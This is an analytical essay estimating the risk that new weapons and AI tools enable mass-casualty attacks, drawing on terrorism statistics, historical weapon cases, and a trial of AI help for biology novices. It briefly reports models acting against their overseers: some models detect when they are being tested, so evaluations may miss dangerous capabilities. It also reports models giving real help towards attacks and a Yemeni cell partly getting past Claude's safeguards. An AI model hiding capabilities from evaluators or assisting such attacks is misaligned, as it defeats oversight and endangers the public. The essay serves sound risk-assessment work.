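Suppose someone invents a weapon that lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people. Bostrom thinks the toll per attacker is about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. In a world of eight billion people, his threshold of 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. Reaching it would take 1,200 successful attackers killing a million people each, but only 12 killing a hundred million each.

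Now suppose that there are exactly 1,200 successful attackers, just enough to devastate civilisation even with the weakest version of the weapon. With 600, civilisation avoids devastation only if each attacker kills fewer than two million people. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30, so going from one million to two million deaths per attacker covers 0.30 of a tenfold step. The whole range, from one million to eight billion, covers about 3.9 steps. Halving the number of attackers therefore prevents devastation in 0.30 / 3.9, or about 8 per cent, of cases. For a range of k tenfold steps, the reduction is 0.30 / k.

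This result depends on the initial number of attackers. One person in a million, the share that Bostrom finds plausible, would be 8,000 people worldwide. If they all succeeded, halving their number would leave 4,000, still more than enough to devastate civilisation in every case, so the risk would not fall. Twelve attackers could devastate civilisation only with a weapon that killed at least a hundred million people per attacker. The range above that point is 1.9 steps, so halving the number of attackers would cut the risk by about 16 per cent.

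When attackers are so rare that even one success in a decade is unlikely, halving people's willingness to attack cuts the chance of a success by close to half. In the invented example with safeguards, the chance of at least one success in ten years would fall from 12 per cent to about 6 if both experts and novices were half as willing.

Efforts to reduce willingness therefore look most useful while few people have access. Bostrom similarly suggests that in the first years of a new technology, when perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory can use it, closer screening of job applicants could noticeably reduce the risk and leave time to prepare other defences. His figure of 5 to 10 per cent also does not account for delay. In the model Sotos uses, halving P doubles the median survival time, and a few extra years could be valuable if people used them to build defences.

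### Why the average death toll misleads

The remaining quantity is harm per success, and the obvious estimate of it is the average death toll of past attacks. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied a database of terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006. Its 9,101 deadly attacks killed 4.35 people on average. The worst, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749, about 7 per cent of all the deaths in the data.

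Above about a dozen deaths, the sizes of attacks fit a power law: the frequency of an attack with x deaths is proportional to x raised to the power −2.38. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are therefore only about 24 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Clauset and colleagues point out that if American heights followed a power law with roughly the same average as now, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

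How reliable an average is depends on the exponent. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, explains that a power law has no finite variance if its exponent is 3 or less, and no finite mean either if it is 2 or less. The exponent for terrorist attacks is 2.38, so their mean is finite, but a single enormous attack can greatly change the measured average. Below 2, the measured average tends to keep growing as more data come in. A real death toll can't exceed the world's population, so the true mean is always finite, but it may depend mostly on events larger than any on record.

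The estimated exponent for chemical and biological attacks is 1.5, but it is based on only 19 cases and counts killed and injured people together. These attacks average 274 casualties. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties, and without it the average would be 11. Clauset and colleagues also say that the recorded figure for Tokyo is too high. Nineteen cases can't establish an exponent, but the difference would matter a great deal if it were real. With an exponent of 1.5, one in ten of the attacks with at least ten casualties would have at least a thousand, compared with about one in 630 at 2.4.

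A later study shows how much the answer depends on the assumed shape of the tail. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely an attack as deadly as the one in New York had been. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed that one, and repeatedly drew random samples from the rest. They fitted a curve to the large attacks in each sample and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths or more. A power law gave about 30 per cent, or 35 per cent when they also estimated from the data where the tail began. Two other heavy-tailed curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, gave 19 and 11 per cent. They couldn't tell from the data which of the three curves was right.

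The last step has the same form as the survival model, with attacks in place of people. Under the power law, roughly one deadly attack in 37,000 is that large, so the chance of at least one among 13,274 attacks is about 30 per cent. The chance of an extreme attack therefore depends strongly on the number of attacks. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4 to 12 per cent chance of another such attack if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 per cent if there were 2,000, and 64 to 94 per cent if there were 10,000.

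Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8 per cent. A tool that mainly increased the number of small attacks might therefore also make a very large one more likely.

An assessor can't simply apply this curve to a new weapon. Clauset and Woodard assume that the process that produces attacks stays roughly the same over time, and a cheap, self-spreading pathogen would violate that assumption. Even for existing weapons, Clauset and Wiegel (2009) note in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* that the pattern holds when researchers separate attacks by type of weapon or by the wealth of the target country, but not when they separate them by region or tactic. Models of how often attacks happen don't solve this problem. When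 Clauset and colleagues adapted one to predict deaths per attack, its highest prediction for any attack was below ten.

It is more useful to estimate the chance of at least one attack above a stated size within a stated period, and to repeat the estimate with several tail shapes. The period should be chosen carefully because, as White points out, an 11 to 35 per cent chance over 40 years sounds ominous, while the same risk per day, around one in 100,000, sounds negligible. A government writing a rule that it will review after ten years should probably ask for the ten-year figure.

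## Checking the estimate against earlier weapons

Several weapons of the past 150 years quickly became much easier to get or use, and historians know roughly what followed. An assessor can use these cases to check the figures drawn from airliners and terrorism databases. For each weapon, the assessor can ask which step of an attack became easier, who took up the weapon, how many people died and what still stopped most attempts.

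| Weapon | What became easier | Main users | Deaths | Remaining bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite, from 1867 | Moving and storing a strong explosive | Revolutionaries, nationalists, a few loners | Rarely more than 20 an attack before 1914 | Getting a large enough charge close to people |
| Aum Shinrikyo's weapons, 1990–95 | Very little | One rich cult | 8 in Matsumoto, 13 in Tokyo | Skill in making and spreading the agents |
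| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Nothing | One insider, according to the FBI | 5 | Few people had the training and access |
| 3D-printed guns, from 2013 | Getting a gun without a seller | Hobbyists, some extremists, rebels in Myanmar | Few outside Myanmar | Ammunition and reliability |
| Small armed drones, from about 2016 | Attacking from the air | Armed groups and drug cartels | 77 in Mexico in 2021–25, by one count | Accuracy and payload |

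### Dynamite

In the early 1860s, the strongest explosive miners could buy was liable to go off when moved. Alfred Nobel patented a much more stable version, dynamite, in 1867. His factories made 11 tonnes that year and about 3,100 tonnes in 1874, mostly for mines, quarries and railways. Anyone who worked with it, or could steal from someone who did, had the means to wreck a building.

In February 1880 a member of the Russian group People's Will, who had found work as a carpenter in the Winter Palace, set off a bomb there that killed 11 people but not the tsar. Irish republicans bombed British cities from 1881 to 1885. Their victims included a seven-year-old boy in Salford, and three of the bombers blew themselves up at London Bridge. Seven policemen died after someone threw a bomb at them in Chicago in May 1886, though some had probably been shot by their colleagues. An anarchist killed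 20 people at a Barcelona opera house in November 1893, and another killed one person in a Paris café three months later.

Historians attribute deaths in the low hundreds to anarchist attacks outside Russia before 1914, including those with knives and pistols. The toll was far higher in Russia, where Anna Geifman's *Thou Shalt Kill* (1993) estimates that revolutionaries killed or wounded more than 9,000 people between 1905 and 1907. The revolutionaries had much the same weapons as the anarchists in Paris, but they belonged to a mass movement in the middle of a revolution, so many more people were willing to use them.

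Dynamite is one of the main cases in *Power to the People* (2020), the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's history of how violent groups adopt new technology. She argues that these groups usually choose cheap, simple, portable tools that are easy to hide and have ordinary uses, rather than the most advanced weapons, and that they usually do so after commercial users have dealt with the early problems. Thirteen years passed between Nobel's patent on dynamite and the Winter Palace bomb. Cronin also argues that newspapers did much to spread the idea abroad by reporting each bombing. Because she chose technologies that violent groups did use, her account explains past adoption better than it predicts which of today's tools such groups will adopt.

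Dynamite allows a rough check on the airline rate of one attempt per million people a year. If a million people had access to it at work between 1880 and 1914, that rate would give about 35 attempts at mass killing. Most bombers of the period targeted officials or property, and the well-known attempts to kill a crowd of strangers probably number fewer than 35. A million is a guess, and more likely too low than too high. So if anything, the airline rate looks high for a weapon that an attacker has to steal or buy, assemble and carry to a crowd.

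One patient man could do far more damage than the anarchists. Andrew Kehoe, a Michigan farmer and school-board treasurer who was angry about taxes, spent months hiding explosives in a school. In May 1927 he used them to kill 38 children and several adults. Farmers used explosives to clear tree stumps, so his purchases attracted little attention.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of written instructions

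Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and recruits from good Japanese science departments. Kallenborn and Ackerman recount that its leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to violence after he failed to win a seat in parliament, and that the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a machine to cause earthquakes.

Between 1990 and 1995 its members tried several times to spread a toxin or a bacterium in and around Tokyo. Investigators have not traced a single death to these attempts. The cult did better with the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. (A fourteenth victim of the subway attack died in 2020.)

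Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They found that the cult's leading chemist had relevant training and succeeded on a small scale, while its leading biologist had trained in a different branch of biology and never mastered the organisms he was trying to use. The cult also spent heavily on a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but the factory never came close to that output.

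Danzig and his colleagues attribute much of this to tacit knowledge. A written procedure gives the steps and quantities but usually leaves out what a healthy batch looks like, which small deviations matter and what to do when something fails for no visible reason. Scientists learn these things by working beside people who already know them. A secret group can recruit a graduate, but it can't easily recruit the experienced colleagues who would have noticed the graduate's mistakes, and it can't ask outsiders for help.

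Governments have had the same trouble. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared Aum with several state programmes. When the Soviet Union built a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, it supplied written procedures and sent specialists from operating plants, but the new plant still needed several years. She argues that secrecy itself hinders these programmes because it separates people who could have solved each other's problems.

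Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which draws on interviews with American bomb designers. Britain and the Soviet Union both took longer to build their first bombs than the United States had, even though British scientists had worked on the American project and Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped practising and training successors, some of the skill could be lost.

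Some evidence points the other way. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought credible. But the laboratory did not ask them to build the bomb, and tacit knowledge matters most at that stage.

Tacit knowledge also becomes less important when a company turns a difficult technique into a kit, a machine or a service. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this deskilling. One of their examples is the 2017 synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because experienced pox virologists did the work. Another is the high-school and undergraduate teams that enter an international genetic engineering competition with projects that only advanced laboratories could have managed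 several years earlier. Experts disagree about how far deskilling has gone. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite some who think the threat is overblown because technical obstacles persist, and a US National Academies study that predicted most of the bottlenecks would eventually be overcome.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, and health officials advised about 10,000 more to take antibiotics for two months. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel said that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

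No step of the attack had become easier for the public. If the FBI was right, one man had both the ability and the motive, and his employer had provided the training, the material and the laboratory. If 10,000 people in the United States had comparable access at any one time between 1990 and 2026, that would be about 370,000 person-years, and the expected number of attacks at the airline rate would be 0.4. One attack is consistent with that rate, but also with a rate several times higher.

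The sender might have been able to kill more than five people. Some of the letters advised their readers to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. Still, a weapon that requires rare expertise doesn't always kill more people than one that anyone can use. The man who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no scientific training and killed 49 people with guns.

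### Printed guns

The American group Defense Distributed published files for a plastic single-shot pistol in May 2013. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department ordered the group to take them down. Even if every download had given a different person a working gun, we would expect only one attempted mass killing every ten years at the airline rate. The lack of massacres with such guns in the following years is therefore unsurprising, and is weak evidence about what would happen if a hundred million people had them.

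Later designs work much better. A semi-automatic carbine released in 2020 was designed for countries with strict gun laws, and fighters opposing Myanmar's military government have used it since the 2021 coup. Extremists have had less success. In October 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with several homemade guns, some containing printed parts, because he wanted to show what such weapons could do. The guns jammed repeatedly and the synagogue door held, but he killed two people nearby. Police said the suspect in the fatal shooting of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024 had a partly printed pistol.

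A printed gun still needs ammunition and is usually less reliable than a factory-made one. Where factory-made guns are easy to buy, printing adds hardly anything to what a would-be killer can already do. It matters more in countries where guns are scarce and for people no dealer would sell to.

### Drones in Mexico

The United States carried out the first modern armed drone strike in Afghanistan in October 2001, and for years few others could do anything similar. *25 Years After 9/11* (Clarke and Broekaert, 2026) describes how armed drones then spread from states to groups such as Hamas, which used them in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Commercial quadcopters, which the Islamic State was arming in Iraq by 2016, made armed drones cheap enough for criminals.

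The best-known figures on drone attacks by Mexican cartels show a steep rise. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023.

Later counts don't continue that series. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found only 221 weaponised drone incidents from 2021 to 2025. *Trump Administration Weighs Drone Strikes on Mexican Cartels* (Latin Times) gives 77 attacks in 2024 and 35 in all of 2023, while the earlier series has 260 in six months of 2023. *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (Sainz, 2026) combines military records with independent data and counts more than 1,000 attacks between 2020 and 2026. The counts probably differ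 because the sources draw on different information. A database built on public reports, for example, will miss bombs dropped on remote villages. Putting the 260 and one of the lower counts in a single series would therefore show a collapse in attacks that may never have happened.

Other evidence suggests use is still growing. Fortune's *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026) describes a steady spread of drones, roadside bombs and car bombs as of September. However, authorities have released no recent nationwide figures on explosive devices. Paddy Ginn of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime told Greater Belize Media that criminal groups were moving from experiments with drones to "structured and repeatable operational use".

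The death toll is low for so many attacks. Only 27 of NCITE's 221 incidents killed anyone, and they killed 77 people in all, about one death for every three incidents. (Sainz mistakenly calls all 221 lethal.) Injuries are more common. ARES's *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions* reports that cartel bombings wounded 16 people in 2022 and 42 in 2023 by August. The army first acknowledged in August 2024 that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers (KEDT 2026).

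Death counts also leave out much of the harm. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* describes the Jalisco New Generation Cartel bombing rural Michoacán until tens of thousands of people left, which deprived a rival of its local support. Håvard Haugstvedt, whose study of 44 incidents is the subject of Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026), compares such campaigns to small-scale strategic bombing. The cartels still struggle with accuracy, but Brookings thinks this matters less now that drones are cheap enough to lose.

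Almost all of this is the work of organisations. La Nueva Familia Michoacana carried out 20 of the attacks that NCITE recorded in 2024, 15 of them within 72 hours. No yearly rate per person could have predicted that burst, which depended on a decision by the group's leaders in the middle of a local war. In 2025 NCITE recorded only two attacks by the group. Clarke and Broekaert summarise an argument by Peter Bergen and David Sterman that a group's strategy and political situation, as well as what drones can do, help explain whether it starts using them.

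Here too, skill seems to spread as people move. Kempkey and colleagues note reports that men linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, though attacks in Mexico had risen well before those reports. They conclude that human skill has spread, but see no sign yet that AI knowledge has.

### Conventional weapons and AI

AI companies can now see some weapons work that investigators used to discover only by examining captured hardware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six conventional-weapons cases that the company shut down: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

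The most striking case is a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and on missiles, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Its members used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once on different tasks. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude why within hours.

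In Russia, what Anthropic judged to be a small freelance team was building software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. It tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. In the other Russian case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau was evading European trade controls. In China, one user drafted specifications for an anti-torpedo system. Another built software for jamming and suppressing air defences, and later added a default scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan. The third user gathered intelligence on foreign microwave weapons for senior officials.

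The six are organised forces or people who worked for them, with the Russian freelancers as a partial exception, and none resembles a lone person who wants to kill strangers. Anthropic says that those who built weapons software already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, so AI sped up their work and supplied labour more than it gave them a new ability. But the Yemeni cell shows that software can replace some of the specialists a group would otherwise have to recruit, which would also matter to a small group.

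The absence of lone attackers from the list is weak evidence that there were none. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and says that they aren't typical. Someone asking how to carry out a simple attack might not have been included.

### Was the fear hype, and is it still?

In September 2026, the journalist and terrorism researcher Peter Bergen used much of this history to argue that officials after 2001 had badly overestimated what terrorists could do with weapons of mass destruction. But he thinks the same fear may now be justified.

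The US government went to war in Iraq in 2003 partly because it feared that Saddam Hussein would give such weapons to al-Qaeda, but he turned out not to have them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led the hunt for the bombers told Bergen that the blasts, rather than the gas, were killing people. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but it managed to make only weak mustard gas. People who plotted ricin attacks in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025 never used the poison. Bergen also counts Aum as a failure, given its resources.

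He is right about the results, but the motive was real. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) reports that after the 2001 attacks, US forces in Afghanistan found laboratories, videotaped experiments, and plans for producing mustard gas and nerve agents. The failures were also partly due to efforts to stop the attackers. American forces killed or captured many of the chlorine bombers, and nobody knows how good the bombs would have become otherwise. Bergen's account of Aum mentions only the subway attack, although the cult had already killed eight people in Matsumoto.

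To show that things have changed, Bergen points to Stanford scientists' use of an AI program to design and make 16 new viruses in August 2026. He also cites Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. In another test he cites, by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, a third of 27 AI models gave real help towards a mass-casualty attack. He finds the present warnings more believable because they come from AI industry leaders instead of politicians.

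This evidence is weaker than Bergen's evidence about the past. The Stanford viruses are not human pathogens, and he accepts that such work is highly complex and needs special laboratories. Boko Haram's use of AI did not involve weapons of mass destruction. The test of 27 models measured what they would tell a user. Trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with AI come closer to measuring what a user could do with that help. Industry leaders know their own systems well but have no special knowledge of terrorists, and their companies can benefit from a reputation for building powerful technology. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning, but not to transform terrorism suddenly.

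Most of what Bergen cites concerns design and planning, whereas Aum's biological work failed at growing the right organism and spreading it. But his evidence shows that violent groups are already trying out the tools. If AI or automation also removed the practical obstacles, there would be no delay while such groups became interested.

### What a run of failures can show

Suppose that groups have made 20 serious attempts to kill more than a thousand people with a chemical or biological weapon, and that all 20 failed. If each attempt had a 14 per cent chance of success, 20 failures would still happen about one time in 20. The assessor can therefore be fairly sure that the chance was no higher than 14 per cent, but can't tell from the failures whether it was 14 per cent or 1 per cent. Another 20 attempts would have a 95 per cent probability of at least one success if the chance were 14 per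 cent, and an 18 per cent probability if it were 1 per cent.

The reasons for the failures are more informative than their number. Suppose an attack requires three difficult steps and a typical group has a one in ten chance of completing each. One attempt in 1,000 would succeed. A tool that guaranteed success at one step would raise this to one in 100, and a tool that guaranteed success at two would raise it to one in ten. With the first tool, 20 attempts would probably still all fail, even though each was ten times as likely to succeed as before. Aum's biological programme failed at more than one step, so it is fairly good evidence that a tool that helps with only one step would not be enough for an attack to succeed.

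The list of known attempts is also incomplete, and the gaps could bias the estimated success rate in either direction. Groups that gave up early or that police broke up quietly may never appear on it, so the share of attempts that succeed could be even lower than it seems. But successes can be missing too. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill in Oregon by contaminating restaurant food with salmonella. Health investigators at first blamed food handlers, and the true cause became known only the following year, after Rajneesh accused members of his own group. A similar attack that no informer exposed could still be recorded as a natural outbreak.

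The absence of any past attack that killed everyone is much weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people can look back only on a history that left someone alive, so nobody could observe such an attack in their past, however likely such attacks were. Danzig and his colleagues compared the risk from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which many chambers turn out to be harmless and some are loaded. A player who has survived several rounds may conclude that the gun is empty because he can't hear from the players who were killed.

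The problem is less serious for smaller attacks. An attack that killed 10,000 people would leave billions alive to learn of it, so an assessor can treat the absence of known terrorist attacks on that scale as real evidence, at least about the years when the weapons were hard to make.

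## Measuring how much AI helps novices in biology

Nearly all the failed biological attacks on record took place before AI could help attackers work out what had gone wrong. If AI can now supply the skill those attackers lacked, their failures are a poor guide to whether future attacks will fail. Three kinds of evidence help assess this: knowledge tests of what a model can answer, controlled trials of what people can do with its help, and records of who is misusing it and for what purpose.

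### Why biology is the central case

A disease that spreads between people copies itself, the property that worried Joy, so the harm it does may depend little on the attacker's resources. If each infected person infects two others, ten initial infections lead to about ten million new ones in the 20th round. An attacker with ten times the resources, who starts with 100 infections, reaches that number only about three rounds sooner. But if each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies out after infecting about ten times the initial number of people, and the attacker's resources matter again. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but they too grow only while each infected person infects more than one other on average.

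Anthrax and toxins hardly spread from person to person, so an attack with them is limited in much the same way as a bombing. With a contagious agent, skill could become the main limit on how many people one attacker can kill. Anthropic said it focused its early safety tests on biological weapons because of the potential consequences.

### What models know

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the questions cover knowledge that is important for competent laboratory work and hard to find on the web.

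Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent in early 2025, which put it ahead of 94 per cent of the experts, as METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) recounts. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and a co-author of the laboratory trial described below wrote the piece.)

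A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. When models did worse than experts, a company could reasonably take their scores as a sign that they would give an attacker little help. Models now do better than experts, and their scores can't show how much they would help. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The test also doesn't measure whether a novice can do the lab work, such as keeping a sample free of contamination.

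### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of AI assistance with laboratory work ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. About four fifths were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

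Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. All participants had a four-hour lesson in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests turned off.

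The five tasks were handling small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and taking a measurement. Together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

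Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, and so did five in the internet group.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
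| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

P is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large in AI's favour if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Growing cells was the only task with a significant result, and only after the researchers left out people who had missed many sessions. Leaving people out can upset the balance that random assignment creates, and when a study compares several tasks, one may show a significant result by chance.

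The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted afterwards because so few people had finished. The model combines all five tasks, allows for differences in skill between participants, and gives an 86 per cent probability that AI helps with a typical task.

Other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. AI helped least with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less, and two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, AI users came to see AI as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced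 that it would have helped them.

### What the result can exclude

Hong and colleagues planned their study on the assumption that AI would raise the completion rate from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected a rise from 12 to 27 per cent. A standard calculation from the actual counts gives a 95 per cent interval for the difference, from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The forecast 15-point gain is therefore very unlikely for these tasks and models. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result.

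The data are still consistent with a doubling from 6.6 to about 13 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size, with so few people finishing, had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The ratio also has a ceiling. Because 6.6 per cent of people succeeded without AI, even perfect help could raise success only about 15-fold. In the invented example used earlier to calculate risk, novices' success rose a thousandfold because they had almost always failed before. AI could have an effect that large only by helping people past obstacles that stop nearly everyone, and the trial had removed several of these by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues caution that their results don't show whether participants could set up a working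 laboratory or complete such a project on their own.

For 2025 models, a roughly 1.4-fold increase in the chance of success is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people would attack. The airline figure alone could be several times too high or too low.

The models have changed a lot since the trial. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, Anthropic says Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, can beat experts on some biology tasks. The trial is now most useful as a baseline because it measured how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disputed.

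Repeating the trial would be slow but not especially expensive. METR estimates that it cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions, but four people worked on the trial for more than a year. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. On that schedule, some models would be in use for months before a trial showed that they needed stronger safeguards. That delay may be acceptable for a model on a company's own servers, but a company can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

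### Why such trials are hard to interpret

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of this type. Hong is a co-author. Most of the difficulties it describes affected the laboratory trial to some extent.

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they study students or professionals, whose motives and persistence differ. A paid undergraduate might give up on a task that a fanatic would repeat for a year. On the other hand, the unstable would-be killer Amodei describes might not attend 35 sessions. Researchers also must choose a particular route to study, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

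Keeping AI away from the comparison group is harder than withholding a new drug. Hong and colleagues blocked it on the devices and network that participants used, but four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using it occasionally for the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Smaller studies may have less control. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that participants may use AI at home or encounter it through ordinary search engines. Either would make AI's benefit look smaller than it is.

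The treatment can also change during the study. Companies update models without announcing it, and one interviewee found that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. Those who have it also get better at using it. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people will be able to do with it after a few years of practice, which an eight-week trial can't measure.

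Researchers disagree about how to respond. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested a protocol with volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It favors describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions can reveal where a model gives bad advice and why users follow it, but they can't put an upper limit on the effect, which policymakers often need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* more modestly recommends stating clearly what a small study had the statistical power to show.

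### Where developers draw the line

Companies usually can't wait for a trial, so they judge the risk themselves before each release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also warn that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

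Claude Opus 4 was one of these models. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education. Participants in the laboratory trial could use Opus 4, and it gave them no large advantage. The precaution may still have been justified, because Anthropic was responding to a possibility and the trial covered only some of the steps.

Anthropic now has one threshold, CB-1, for existing chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for novel ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon. In the risk calculation, a CB-1 model mainly increases the number of people able to attack and their chance of success. A CB-2 model might also increase the harm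 from each successful attack, since doctors may have no vaccine or treatment for a new agent.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capability but not CB-2. It has also judged, without much confidence, that each of its recent Mythos models falls short of CB-2. Anthropic (2026) called this a "much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, in that model's *System Card* (2026). In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

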